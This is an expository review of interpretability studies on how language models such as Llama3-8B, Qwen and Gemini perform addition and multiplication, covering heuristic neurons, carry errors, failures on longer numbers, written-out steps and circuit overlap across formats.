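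In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent of additions below 100 correctly. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were exactly ten too small and 27.9 per cent exactly ten too large, so most still had the correct last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider two explanations, a failed carry and a flawed conversion of the internal result into answer scores. A missed carry can only make a sum too small, so it cannot explain the answers that were too large. A flawed conversion plausibly could, since some of the neurons involved boost answers at regular intervals, and a neuron that boosts every tenth number would boost both 58 and 68. But weak range rules would produce the same errors, so these percentages alone do not favour the circles over the bag of heuristics.

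### What happens inside Llama3-8B when it fails

Nikankin and colleagues looked directly for the cause of errors and considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. The model might have too few rules for a given prompt, or the rules might exist but promote the right answer too weakly. The second failure could happen because a neuron doesn't fire on some matching prompts, or because its value vector gives the right answer a low score. For example, a neuron for even first operands might fire on most prompts that fit its rule but not on 226 - 68.

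They randomly sampled 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly. To test whether the model fails because too few heuristics apply, they counted the heuristic neurons whose rules matched each prompt. The prompts it answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average. To test whether the heuristics support the right answer too weakly, they multiplied each heuristic neuron's activation by the score its value vector gives to the right answer, and summed the products. This sum was slightly higher on average for the prompts it answered correctly. They concluded that failures come mainly from weak support for the right answer rather than a lack of heuristics.

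The count is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the model fails where it has few rules, but one particular rule could still be missing. Twenty neurons for results between 150 and 180 don't help the model choose between 158 and 168, and a prompt could match all twenty without matching any neuron for the last digit. The count also includes every neuron whose label fits the prompt, whether or not it fires.

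There is much less evidence for weak support. With 50 prompts in each group, a difference in averages of less than about 0.4 standard deviations could easily be chance, and the reported difference is small. The mix of operators may also matter. If the sample covers all four in proportion to the number of possible prompts, more than half of the failures should be divisions, because the model gets 8 per cent of about 90,000 divisions wrong and only 4 per cent of 45,451 subtractions. Additions would make up a larger share of the correct prompts than of the failures. Any difference between the groups could then partly reflect the difference between division and addition.

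A more basic problem is that the measure ignores the logits of wrong answers. Suppose the heuristic neurons add 3.0 to the logit of the right answer on two sums. They add 2.5 to the strongest wrong answer on the first sum and 3.2 on the second. If nothing else contributes, the model gets the first right and the second wrong, although the measure is the same for both. The outcome depends on the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. The heuristics could therefore explain the errors much better than the slight difference in totals suggests, or they could explain very little. The measure also requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it doesn't indicate which wrong answer the model will produce.

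*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* provides stronger evidence that the rules exist but fire incorrectly. The researchers tested three Llama models on arithmetic problems written in symbols, as Python code and as word problems. For each combination of formats, they looked for up to 600 pairs of operands that a model handles correctly in one format but not in the other. They recorded the activations of the heuristic neurons that matter in all three formats at the last token of the successful run, then copied those activations into the failed run. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction.

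The neurons that failed can evidently produce the right answer when given the right activations. However, activations from a successful run already favour that answer, so copying them partly supplies it. The experiment doesn't identify which neurons were at fault, and it covers only sums that the model can do in at least one format. The model might still lack a rule it needs for sums it always gets wrong.

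### Errors at the edge of a carry

Several studies from 2026 examine which mistakes models make over thousands of problems. In the most detailed, *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that errors cluster at a boundary. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left, so for each digit it has to predict the carry from columns it has not yet written.

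They propose that it does this by estimating a continuous quantity, the carry potential Φ, and rounding it down. To calculate Φ for a column, one adds up everything to its right and divides by the value of the column. In 226 + 68, the part to the right of the hundreds is 26 + 68 = 94, so Φ for the hundreds column is 0.94 and the carry is 0. If the estimate is slightly too high, it passes 1 and the model answers 394 instead of 294. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the probability of such an error is

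P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers unwarranted ones.

Errors in Qwen3-4B followed this curve closely. They were frequent when Φ was near a whole number and rare when it was about halfway between two whole numbers. The best fit, at σ ≈ 0.05, accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80). With this much noise, the model would get 226 + 68 wrong about one time in nine, but almost never 226 + 21, where Φ is 0.47. Someone who simply forgets carries would show a different pattern, because a carry is as easy to forget when Φ is 1.5 as when it is 1.02.

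*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in larger models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. The paper calls an error a close carry if the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. When mistakes were sorted by how far off the first wrong digit was and by the sum of the column to its right, the two close-carry combinations were much more common than any other. Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. Some of the models tested can reason before they answer, so these results describe their behaviour rather than what happens in a single step.

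The errors cluster at boundaries, as expected from a set of range rules, but the boundaries are those of decimal notation. This fits an approximate procedure better than a collection of unrelated rules, whose edges would not be expected to coincide with carries. It doesn't exclude narrow rules, because both studies average over the digits involved. For example, if different neurons handle 4 + 5 and 2 + 7, one pair may cause many more unwarranted carries than the other, and an average over all columns that add up to 9 would hide the difference.

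The noise σ in the formula also partly reflects our ignorance. A network's activations on a given prompt are essentially the same every time, so if it gets one sum right and another with the same Φ wrong, some feature of the operands makes the difference. In the formula, σ summarises the effect of every such feature left out, which could include narrow rules.

### Wrong digits that keep their parity

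The carry formula fails for multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products, from single-digit problems up to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. For two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula fitted the error rates worse than a flat line. Accuracy still fell as the number of columns with a carry increased, except in the largest problems, where too few products had no carries for a useful comparison.

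The errors in Qwen3.5-2B followed a different pattern. Its wrong answers differed from the right ones by 1.1 per cent on average. It got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7 per cent of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both even or both odd). By chance, this would happen about 44 per cent of the time, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. For 47 × 34 = 1598, for example, 1578 is a much more likely mistake than 1588. A carry that is off by one changes the digit's parity, so off-by-one carries can explain very few of these errors. In the two highest columns, by contrast, most errors were off by one.

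Heuristics could produce this pattern. The numbers 1598 and 1578 both end in 8 and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, whereas 1588 leaves no remainder. A last-digit rule and a rule about division by 4 would therefore exclude 1588 but leave 1578 as a competitor. Nikankin and colleagues searched for rules based on remainders after division by 4, among others, in Llama3-8B. Bolton and colleagues suggest instead that the model represents parity more robustly than the exact digit, which fits the work on circles. They studied only the answers, and propose patching experiments to find the cause.

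The pattern also appears only in some models. Wrong tens digits had the correct parity 69.5 per cent of the time in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9 per cent in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but only as often as expected by chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two got fewer than 30 per cent of the products right, and may have been close to guessing on the larger ones. But low accuracy doesn't explain the difference within the Qwen family, where the 0.8B model had a weaker pattern than the 2B model despite being more accurate (60.8 against 56.4 per cent). A list of typical errors for one model may therefore be wrong even for a closely related model.

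### Predicting the exact wrong answer

A much more demanding test would use the heuristic neurons to predict which wrong answer a model gives to sums that played no part in finding or labelling them. For each candidate answer *n*, one would calculate

S(*n*) = *h*₁*v*₁(*n*) + *h*₂*v*₂(*n*) + …,

where *h* is the activation of a labelled heuristic neuron on the new sum and *v*(*n*) is the score that its value vector gives to *n*. The prediction is the number with the highest total. This takes the competitors into account and doesn't require the right answer.

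The choice of neurons matters, because a model's logits are themselves built from the contributions of all its parts. Someone who reads every part and adds everything up will reproduce the model's answer, right or wrong, without having explained anything. The test is informative only if it is restricted to the labelled neurons. A harder version would not read activations at all but would infer them from the labels, for instance by assuming that a 150-180 neuron fires at its usual strength whenever the result lies in that range. Success there would mean that the written rules predict the model's mistakes without anyone running it. (Running the circuit alone and comparing its mistakes with the full model's is a different test, error agreement.)

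Overall accuracy is a poor score for these predictions. Llama3-8B gets 96 per cent of subtractions right, so always predicting the right answer would be 96 per cent accurate and would miss every error. The score should therefore count separately the errors the method predicts correctly and the right answers it wrongly expects to be errors. The method should also beat simple guesses. For GPT-J's additions, always guessing that the model's answer is ten too small would be correct for 45.7 per cent of the wrong numerical answers.

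The closest attempts use probes trained on a model's whole internal vector. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) successfully trained one probe to read the answer the model is about to give and another to read the right answer, then used the difference between them to predict whether the first digit would be wrong. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues could read the digit the model was about to write with 98.8 per cent accuracy, the right digit with 94.9 per cent, and whether the two would match with 82.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds because they read the final layer, where their probe, as they point out, effectively copies the model's own last step.

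Their correction experiment indicates that most of the errors come from the carry. One probe estimated the sum of the digits in the current column and another estimated the carry potential. If the model's digit was inconsistent with both estimates, the method replaced it. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. In a variant without any tolerance for uncertain carries, replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy from 86.7 to 96.0 per cent, while replacing the estimated column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

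None of these studies starts from labelled heuristic neurons, so none tests whether the bag of heuristics predicts a model's errors. Such a test could label the neurons on some operands, then compare the predicted wrong answers with the real ones on the rest. Llama3-8B gets about 1,800 subtractions in the studied range wrong, which is enough for this test.

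## What goes wrong when numbers get longer than those in training?

Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristic neurons of Llama3-8B using operands up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. Larger numbers need several tokens. The tokenizer splits 357642 into 357 and 642, and the model writes a six-digit answer as two three-digit groups, starting with the upper one. A neuron labeled as responding to results between 150 and 180 may still fire during such a sum, but the label doesn't specify whether it responds to the upper group, the lower group or both. The label also doesn't cover carries between groups, because single-token answers never involve them.

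Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. It is hard to test on a published model such as Llama3-8B, because Meta has not released the training text, which may contain a few six-digit sums. The clearest evidence comes from models that researchers trained on sums of known length.

### A carry between two tokens

Take 357642 + 218359 = 576001, split as Llama3-8B splits it:

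| | Upper group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 357 | 642 |
| Second number | 218 | 359 |
| Each group added separately | 575 | 1001 |
| Right answer | 576 | 001 |

The model has to write 576 before it writes the lower group. Rules that respond only to 357 and 218 favour 575. A rule for results between 550 and 600 supports 575 and 576 equally, but a last-digit rule for 7 + 8 and a rule for odd results support only 575. The model writes 575 unless other neurons respond to the lower groups and outweigh these rules. Even if it then gets the lower group right, the answer is 575001, which is too small by 1,000.

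Two lower groups chosen at random add up to 1,000 or more in 499,500 of the million possible cases, so a model that ignored them would get the upper group wrong in about half of all six-digit additions. To do better, it only has to determine whether the lower sum reaches 1,000. Coarse range rules would be enough for 900 + 800 or 100 + 200, but they would struggle with 642 + 359, which is only 1 over the threshold. Changing 357642 + 218359 to 357642 + 218357 lowers the answer from 576001 to 575999, so a change in the prompt's last digit changes the first token of the answer.

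### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that language models guess such carries with a simple rule. To write a digit, the model adds the digits in that column and estimates the incoming carry from the next column to the right, ignoring the columns beyond it. When adding two numbers, that next column never produces a carry if its digits sum to 8 or less, and always produces one if they sum to 10 or more. If they sum to 9, the carry depends on columns the rule ignores, so the model has to guess. In 357642 + 218359, the hundreds digits are 6 and 3, so a model that follows the rule has an even chance of writing 575 instead of 576 as the first three digits.

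They first tested two models that write one digit at a time, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, on three-digit sums. While the models were producing the hundreds digit, probes recovered the answer's units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, where chance is 10 per cent, and the tens digit notably more often. They then built five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. Mistakes in the hundreds digit were concentrated in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, such as 246 + 155 and 256 + 142.

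One test of Llama-3-8B used three sets of six-digit sums: sums with no carries, sums where the hundreds column itself produced a carry, and sums where a carry from the tens passed through a hundreds column adding up to 9, as in 111382 + 111634. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply only in the third set. This is the best direct evidence that Llama's errors on long sums occur where the worked example predicts. But the test included no sums like 357642 + 218357, whose hundreds digits add up to 9 without a carry. Such sums would distinguish a model that guesses from one that always assumes no carry, since both would fail on the third set.

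The numerical fit is weaker than it looks. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1 and Mistral's 94.6. But their calculation gives equal weight to all 19 possible digit sums. With random digits, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9, so guessing the carry in those cases should give about 95 per cent. If the test digits were random, Gemma must have got at least seven in ten of those cases right, so it evidently uses some information from digits further to the right. The same correction lowers the prediction for adding four numbers from 88 to 85 per cent. The general trend still holds, since accuracy fell as the problems included more numbers and the carry became harder to guess.

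The noisy-carry formula that Wen and colleagues fitted to Qwen3-4B instead predicts that errors depend on how close the sum of the lower groups is to 1,000. At the noise level they found, the model would miss the carry in 642 + 359 = 1,001 about 49 per cent of the time, but would err on 601 + 302 = 903 only about 3 per cent of the time. With a strict one-digit lookahead, both would be equally hard, because the leading digits, 6 and 3, add up to 9 in each. Testing Llama3-8B on a few hundred six-digit sums of these two types would show which description fits it better.

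### Training on known lengths

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they fit equally well with "quus", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The past answers don't determine which operation the person was using. Similarly, a catalogue of heuristics that reproduces addition up to 300 is compatible with almost any behaviour above 300.

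To measure what models do beyond the examples, the researchers fine-tuned several of them on 50,000 additions each, with operands up to a fixed number of digits. They then tested longer operands and counted an answer only if every digit was right. Some of the results were:

| Model and longest operand in training | Training method | Trained lengths | 1-2 digits longer | 3-4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
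| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | ordinary | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | added number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | column positions | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | ordinary | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | added number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The added features give the model each number's rough size and its position on circles whose periods are powers of ten. Extra training objectives also reward internal vectors that encode information such as a digit's column and the pattern of carries. The model still writes its answer as ordinary text.

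Barman and colleagues then used linear probes to check what Llama-3.2-1B represents at the point where the answer begins, on sums of numbers below 1,000. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probes recovered the last digit of the first operand 87.0 per cent of the time and that of the second 98.1 per cent of the time. The sum was another matter:

| Remainder of the sum after division by | Chance | Ordinary training | Added number features |
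|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The added training made the sum's last digit easy to read, but accuracy on numbers with three or four extra digits stayed at 0.1 per cent, so good circles for the last digit are not enough for long addition. The period-100 circle, which would also give the tens digit, remained poor.

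The ordinary model must determine the last digit somewhere, since it gets 94 per cent of sums within its trained lengths right, but it may do so at a later token or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The probes also covered only numbers of up to three digits, while the collapse occurs at 16 digits and beyond. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a failure to represent longer numbers from a failure to add them.

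### Four failures in a very small model

A score of zero doesn't show which part of the task failed. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) examines the failure stage by stage in transformers with one or two layers. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, describes inputs that differ systematically from the training data.) The models were trained on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, padded with leading zeros where needed, as in 49+07=056. These additions include every combination of two digits and an incoming carry that column addition can require, so failure on three-digit sums could not be due to a digit combination missing from training.

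The one-layer model with ordinary position encoding got 92 per cent of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani padded the same sums with zeros to fit the three-digit layout, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08 per cent, even though the numbers were no larger and the arithmetic was the same. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the padded sums to 44 per cent but lowered it on the original layout to 59 per cent.

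With the layout problem reduced, the model misused the hundreds digit. In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there was a carry and 0 otherwise, so a model can treat it as a carry flag. On 241 + 320, that rule gives 0 in the hundreds instead of 5. The flag digit's logit averaged 99 to 288 higher than the true digit's in three test sets. Adding training examples aimed at the confusion reversed this preference, putting the true digit ahead by 30 to 110, while adding the same amount of duplicate data did not. Complete answers were still right at most 4.5 per cent of the time.

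The model now often had the upper digits right but attached the wrong lower digits to them. On sums without a carry into the hundreds, the top two digits were right 69 per cent of the time, but both lower digits were right in only 5 per cent of those cases. Shintani compared several equally large sets of extra examples, starting from a model with the carry problem repaired. Training on lower digits in combination with the correct upper digits raised the share of fully correct answers to 54 to 70 per cent across the three test sets, compared with 31 to 42 per cent for the control set. A two-layer model reached 72 to 75 per cent with the same kind of training.

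Among the two-layer model's remaining wrong answers that had correct upper digits, 95 to 97 per cent were wrong only in the tens digit. That digit tended to be too small when the tens column produced no carry and too large when it did. A further set of examples aimed at this tendency raised accuracy on the hardest sums from 66 to 82 per cent and beat the control in nine of ten training runs. However, the direction of the error is weak evidence for a specific fault. Wrong digits picked at random would usually show the same pattern, because the correct tens digit averages about 6 without a carry and about 3 with one.

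The carry flag is an unusually clear example of a heuristic that always works on the training problems but fails outside them. The other failures are less specific to heuristics. Every repair added training examples, so the later scores measure what the model could learn from them and no longer show how it extends two-digit addition by itself. Shintani inferred the stages from answers, logits and attention patterns, without tracing a full circuit.

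### Tokens and positions

Tokenisation can also misalign the digits of two numbers. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 357642 becomes 357 and 642. The final token of the first number contains only the units digit, while the final token of the second contains the hundreds, tens and units. No token in one number covers the same place values as a token in the other, so a rule that correctly adds 456 and 642 would not help with this sum. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work in which grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic.

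The order in which the model writes digits also matters. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) includes a version of addition with the digits reversed, so the model writes the units first and 576001 becomes 100675. When the model reaches a column, it has already written the columns that determine the carry into it. It therefore doesn't have to look ahead, but it still has to match up the right digits.

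Ordinary position encodings give a transformer each token's place in the sequence, but they don't mark which column a digit belongs to. The column positions in the fine-tuning results above supply that information without any instructions for carrying. They raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training from 0 to 34.2 per cent, which suggests that much of its collapse was a failure to line up digits. Shintani tried simplified encodings of a similar kind, one of them inspired by the same earlier work, and found almost no gain in complete answers. This may be because Qwen3-0.6B was trained on operands of many lengths, while Shintani's models were trained on a single layout, with no examples of how columns shift when numbers grow.

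Neither tokens nor positions make long addition impossible. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which handles numbers digit by digit. The original model and a version fine-tuned on practice problems both became less accurate as numbers grew. The edited models solved all 100 test problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent had been able to run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits. The mechanism marks columns that generate a carry or pass one on, then combines the marks before writing each digit. In 357642 + 218359, the units generate a carry and the tens and hundreds pass it on, so the thousands digit goes up by one. Ordinary training didn't lead this model to work this way, even though a transformer can do it in a single step per digit.

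### Errors from imprecise attention

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on how a model adds. Each step of a long sum needs only a few digits, which the attention mechanism has to pick out from many similar tokens. If it gives slightly too much weight to the irrelevant tokens, each one adds a small error to the model's internal vector. The total error grows with the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token when that total crosses a threshold.

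They treat the largest error that occurs while the model writes an answer as a vector with *q* components, each drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the length *c*. The accuracy is the probability that the vector's length stays below the threshold:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ(*x*, *y*) is the part of its defining integral between 0 and *y*. The parameter *r* measures the noise relative to the threshold, and *q* is roughly the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2, the formula becomes

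accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

With *r* = 0.0039, this gives an accuracy of over 99.9 per cent for 5-digit numbers, 92 per cent for 10 digits, 47 per cent for 20 and 15 per cent for 40. DeepSeek R1's fitted values for addition are close to these, with *q* = 2.33. Accuracy stays nearly flat at first and then drops steeply, whereas a fixed, independent chance of error at each digit would lower it from the beginning.

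Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning enabled, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. The formula fitted the results well, with some deviations, but failed completely for ordinary addition in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that this model used different methods for different lengths. When they gave it a seven-step procedure that avoided the word "addition", the formula fitted.

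Accuracy follows the same curve even when the prompt supplies the algorithm, which they cite against the view that models match patterns instead of following algorithms. A model that has been told every step and still fails on longer numbers may be following a sound procedure imprecisely. They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply by treating numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Its accuracy rose above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This supports the idea that finding the right digit is a large part of the difficulty.

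The fit is weaker evidence about the cause. Many smooth curves with two adjustable parameters can fit a decline from 100 per cent towards zero, and a version in which the errors grow with the square root of the length fitted equally well on average. Nobody measured the attention errors directly. The one complete failure was also on plain addition, where the rival explanation is inconsistent methods, and the researchers concede that they found some evidence of these.

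The formula also doesn't predict which sums of a given length will fail. It assigns the same risk to 357642 + 218359 and 357111 + 218222 because both add six-digit numbers, although only the first has a carry into the upper group. Baeumel and colleagues found large differences in error rate between sums of equal length. Imprecise attention and narrow rules could both contribute to the errors, with length determining the average error rate and the digits determining which sums fail.

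### What the bag of heuristics predicts

An account predicts a failure if someone who knew the rules beforehand could have named the wrong answer. By this standard, the bag-of-heuristics account predicts 575 for the upper half of the worked example, if the rules found for short sums are the only ones at work. It also predicts that a model trained on two-digit sums might use the hundreds digit as a carry flag. In both cases, the rule is right throughout the range where the model learned it, and its content determines the error outside that range. But a learned column procedure could contain the same carry flag, so the error doesn't prove that the rest of the model is a patchwork of heuristics.

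Other failures are merely compatible with the account. Narrow rules might look one digit ahead, two digits or none, and no catalogue of neurons for sums below 300 determines which. The account also permits a collapse to zero when numbers become one digit longer, but it would have permitted a gradual decline just as easily. Position encoding explains the failure on 049+007 more directly, because the arithmetic there is unchanged. (Other changes of format, such as writing a sum in words, raise the separate question of whether the model uses the same circuit.)

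Testing the labelled neurons of Llama3-8B on longer sums could settle some of this. The prompts 357642 + 218359 and 357642 + 218357 need 576 and 575 as their first tokens. For each prompt, a researcher could measure how much the neurons found on short sums add to the logit of 576 relative to that of 575. If the difference is the same in both, those neurons contain no information about the carry, and a model that gets both sums right must be using something else. If the difference shifts towards the correct token in each prompt, the neurons' rules are broader than their labels suggest. None of these studies tested the heuristic neurons on such pairs.

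### What changes when the model writes out its steps

Worked from the right, 357642 + 218359 becomes six small additions: 2 + 9 = 11, 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, 7 + 8 + 1 = 16, 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and 3 + 2 = 5. No step's result exceeds 19, however long the numbers are, so a bag of heuristics that works for very small sums would be enough for the arithmetic. The model no longer has to predict a distant carry because it has already written that carry down. But it must pick out the right digits, keep its place and copy the result correctly, which all get harder as the text grows.

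Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't always make it more accurate on long numbers. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, with its built-in reasoning mode off, 100 sums at each of several lengths. At 35 digits, it got 26 per cent right when it answered directly and 14 per cent when asked for a brief plan and a step-by-step calculation. With a prompt that supplied an exact column-by-column procedure, it got 39 per cent right, down from 90 per cent at five digits.

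The model often didn't follow the procedure it appeared to be using. Only 24 of those 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct written steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote a zero as the result of every column and then gave the right answer, 96460. The written steps evidently hadn't produced the sum, so anyone studying such an answer would still have to explain how the model calculated it.

In smaller models, the final answer depends heavily on what the model has just written. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested three models with one to three billion parameters on school word problems. Their final answers matched the last number in their working 96 to 97 per cent of the time, and at least 90 per cent of the time even when the answer was wrong. When Liu left the intermediate steps intact but replaced the correct answer in the working with a wrong number, accuracy on problems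 the models had previously solved fell to between 1 and 8 per cent. If the last number was missing, the models could sometimes complete the calculation from the earlier steps. A model may therefore copy the final answer from its written-out solution without doing any addition at that point, so a circuit found there would be a poor guide to how the model adds.

*Sketchpad* (2026) breaks the calculation into much smaller steps. It shows Qwen3.5-0.8B a small image of three cells at a time, and the model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 such steps. Longer numbers require more steps but no new kinds of step. The narrowest margin is 3.02 logits. The system answered all 220 problems in a comparison that included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits.

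The strongest of the ten other models in that comparison answered 217 of the 220, so large numbers alone no longer make the best systems fail. That score counts final answers and doesn't show how much working the model did to reach them. Bie and colleagues came closer to measuring unaided addition by asking models from 2025 and earlier to write only the answer. Most made a noticeable number of errors by 20 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which could run a program to do the sum.

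## Do similar queries use the same circuit?

A specification extracted from one set of queries is reusable only if the model answers other queries with the same parts. The prompts "226 + 68 =" and "226 - 68 =" differ in one token, the operator. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B uses the same three attention heads in both prompts to copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. These heads also matter for multiplication and division.

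The neurons that do the calculation differ more. Nikankin and colleagues compared the lists of 3,200 important neurons for the four operators and found an average overlap of 0.54 between any two. From this they conclude that roughly 45 per cent of each operator's neurons are unique to it, which seems too high. Circuit overlap divides the neurons on both lists by the neurons on either. If two lists are equally long and have an overlap of *J*, the share of each list that also appears on the other is

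2*J* / (1 + *J*).

For *J* = 0.54, the two operators' lists share 70 per cent of their neurons, or about 2,240 of the 3,200 in each. The 45 per cent figure appears to describe the combined list instead, where 46 per cent of the neurons belong to only one operator. Two lists drawn at random from the same layers would share about 1.4 per cent.

Overlap also depends on the size of the circuits. All six attention heads in the subtraction circuit are among the twenty in the multiplication circuit, but the overlap is only 0.30.

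Even a shared neuron may follow different rules for addition and subtraction. On a grid of operands, additions with results between 150 and 180 lie along a different diagonal from subtractions with results in that range. A neuron that responds to those subtractions may respond to additions with other results, so Nikankin and colleagues label the neurons separately for each operator. A specification for subtraction would likewise need to be checked on addition before anyone reused it there.

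### The same sum in digits and in words

"44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" are the same arithmetic problem written in different formats. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each problem had two or three terms of two or three digits. Every problem was given in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, each time after one worked example in the same format.

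To find the circuits, they compared each prompt with a copy in which plus and minus were swapped. They gave each MLP neuron at the last position a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the swapped copy) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how much a small change in the neuron's activation shifts the model's preference from its answer to the swapped prompt towards its answer to the original prompt. Both answers are the model's own, whether right or wrong. The researchers averaged each neuron's scores over all the problems in a format and kept the top 1 per cent of neurons as that format's circuit.

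| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Share of each circuit in common | Median correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% | 0.38 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% | 0.32 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% | 0.29 |

The overlap of 0.145 is far above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random circuits of this size, although three quarters of the English circuit lies outside the digit circuit. Circuits also vary with the sample, even when the task and format stay the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade text, traced circuits on two halves of the same data and found that their connections overlapped by only 65 to 80 per cent. De Varda and colleagues do not report this same-format overlap for their arithmetic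 circuits, so some of the difference between formats could be sampling noise.

Models whose English circuit overlaps more with their digit circuit are better at English sums (*r* = 0.75). The correlation is 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but with 13 models the Italian correlation could be due to chance. A more capable model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap for unrelated reasons, so the comparison of single problems within one model is more informative.

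For each problem written in words, the loading is the sum of the scores of the neurons in the digit circuit, which is roughly the share of the model's preference that passes through those neurons. Problems that a model solved had higher loadings than those it missed, and the correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was 0.38, so loading accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in correctness. Difficulty could explain part of the correlation, because a three-term sum with carries might both engage the circuit less and come out wrong more often.

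The scores rely on a linear approximation, so de Varda and colleagues also copied the real activations of the digit circuit from the original prompt into the swapped one. The more this restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to solve the problem. This correlation was positive in 35 of 38 model-format combinations and much stronger than with random neurons.

Because the swapped prompt changes the operation but keeps the numbers, the method finds neurons that distinguish addition from subtraction and misses many of the single-operand rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the first number is between 40 and 50 has the same activation on 44 + 22 and 44 - 22, so it scores zero even if the model needs it for both. A low loading in Italian might therefore partly mean that the model didn't identify the operation.

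### An unused circuit and a used one

Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, and a high loading made a correct answer more likely but not certain. De Varda and colleagues conclude that an unused circuit predicts failure better than a used one predicts success.

A bag of heuristics should behave this way. If the neurons that promote the right answer don't fire, only luck or some other mechanism can produce it. Even when they do fire, the result depends on the right answer's margin over its strongest competitor, which the loading doesn't measure. But some of the asymmetry comes from low accuracy. In Italian, the median model gets 93 per cent of the problems wrong, so always predicting failure would be right just as often.

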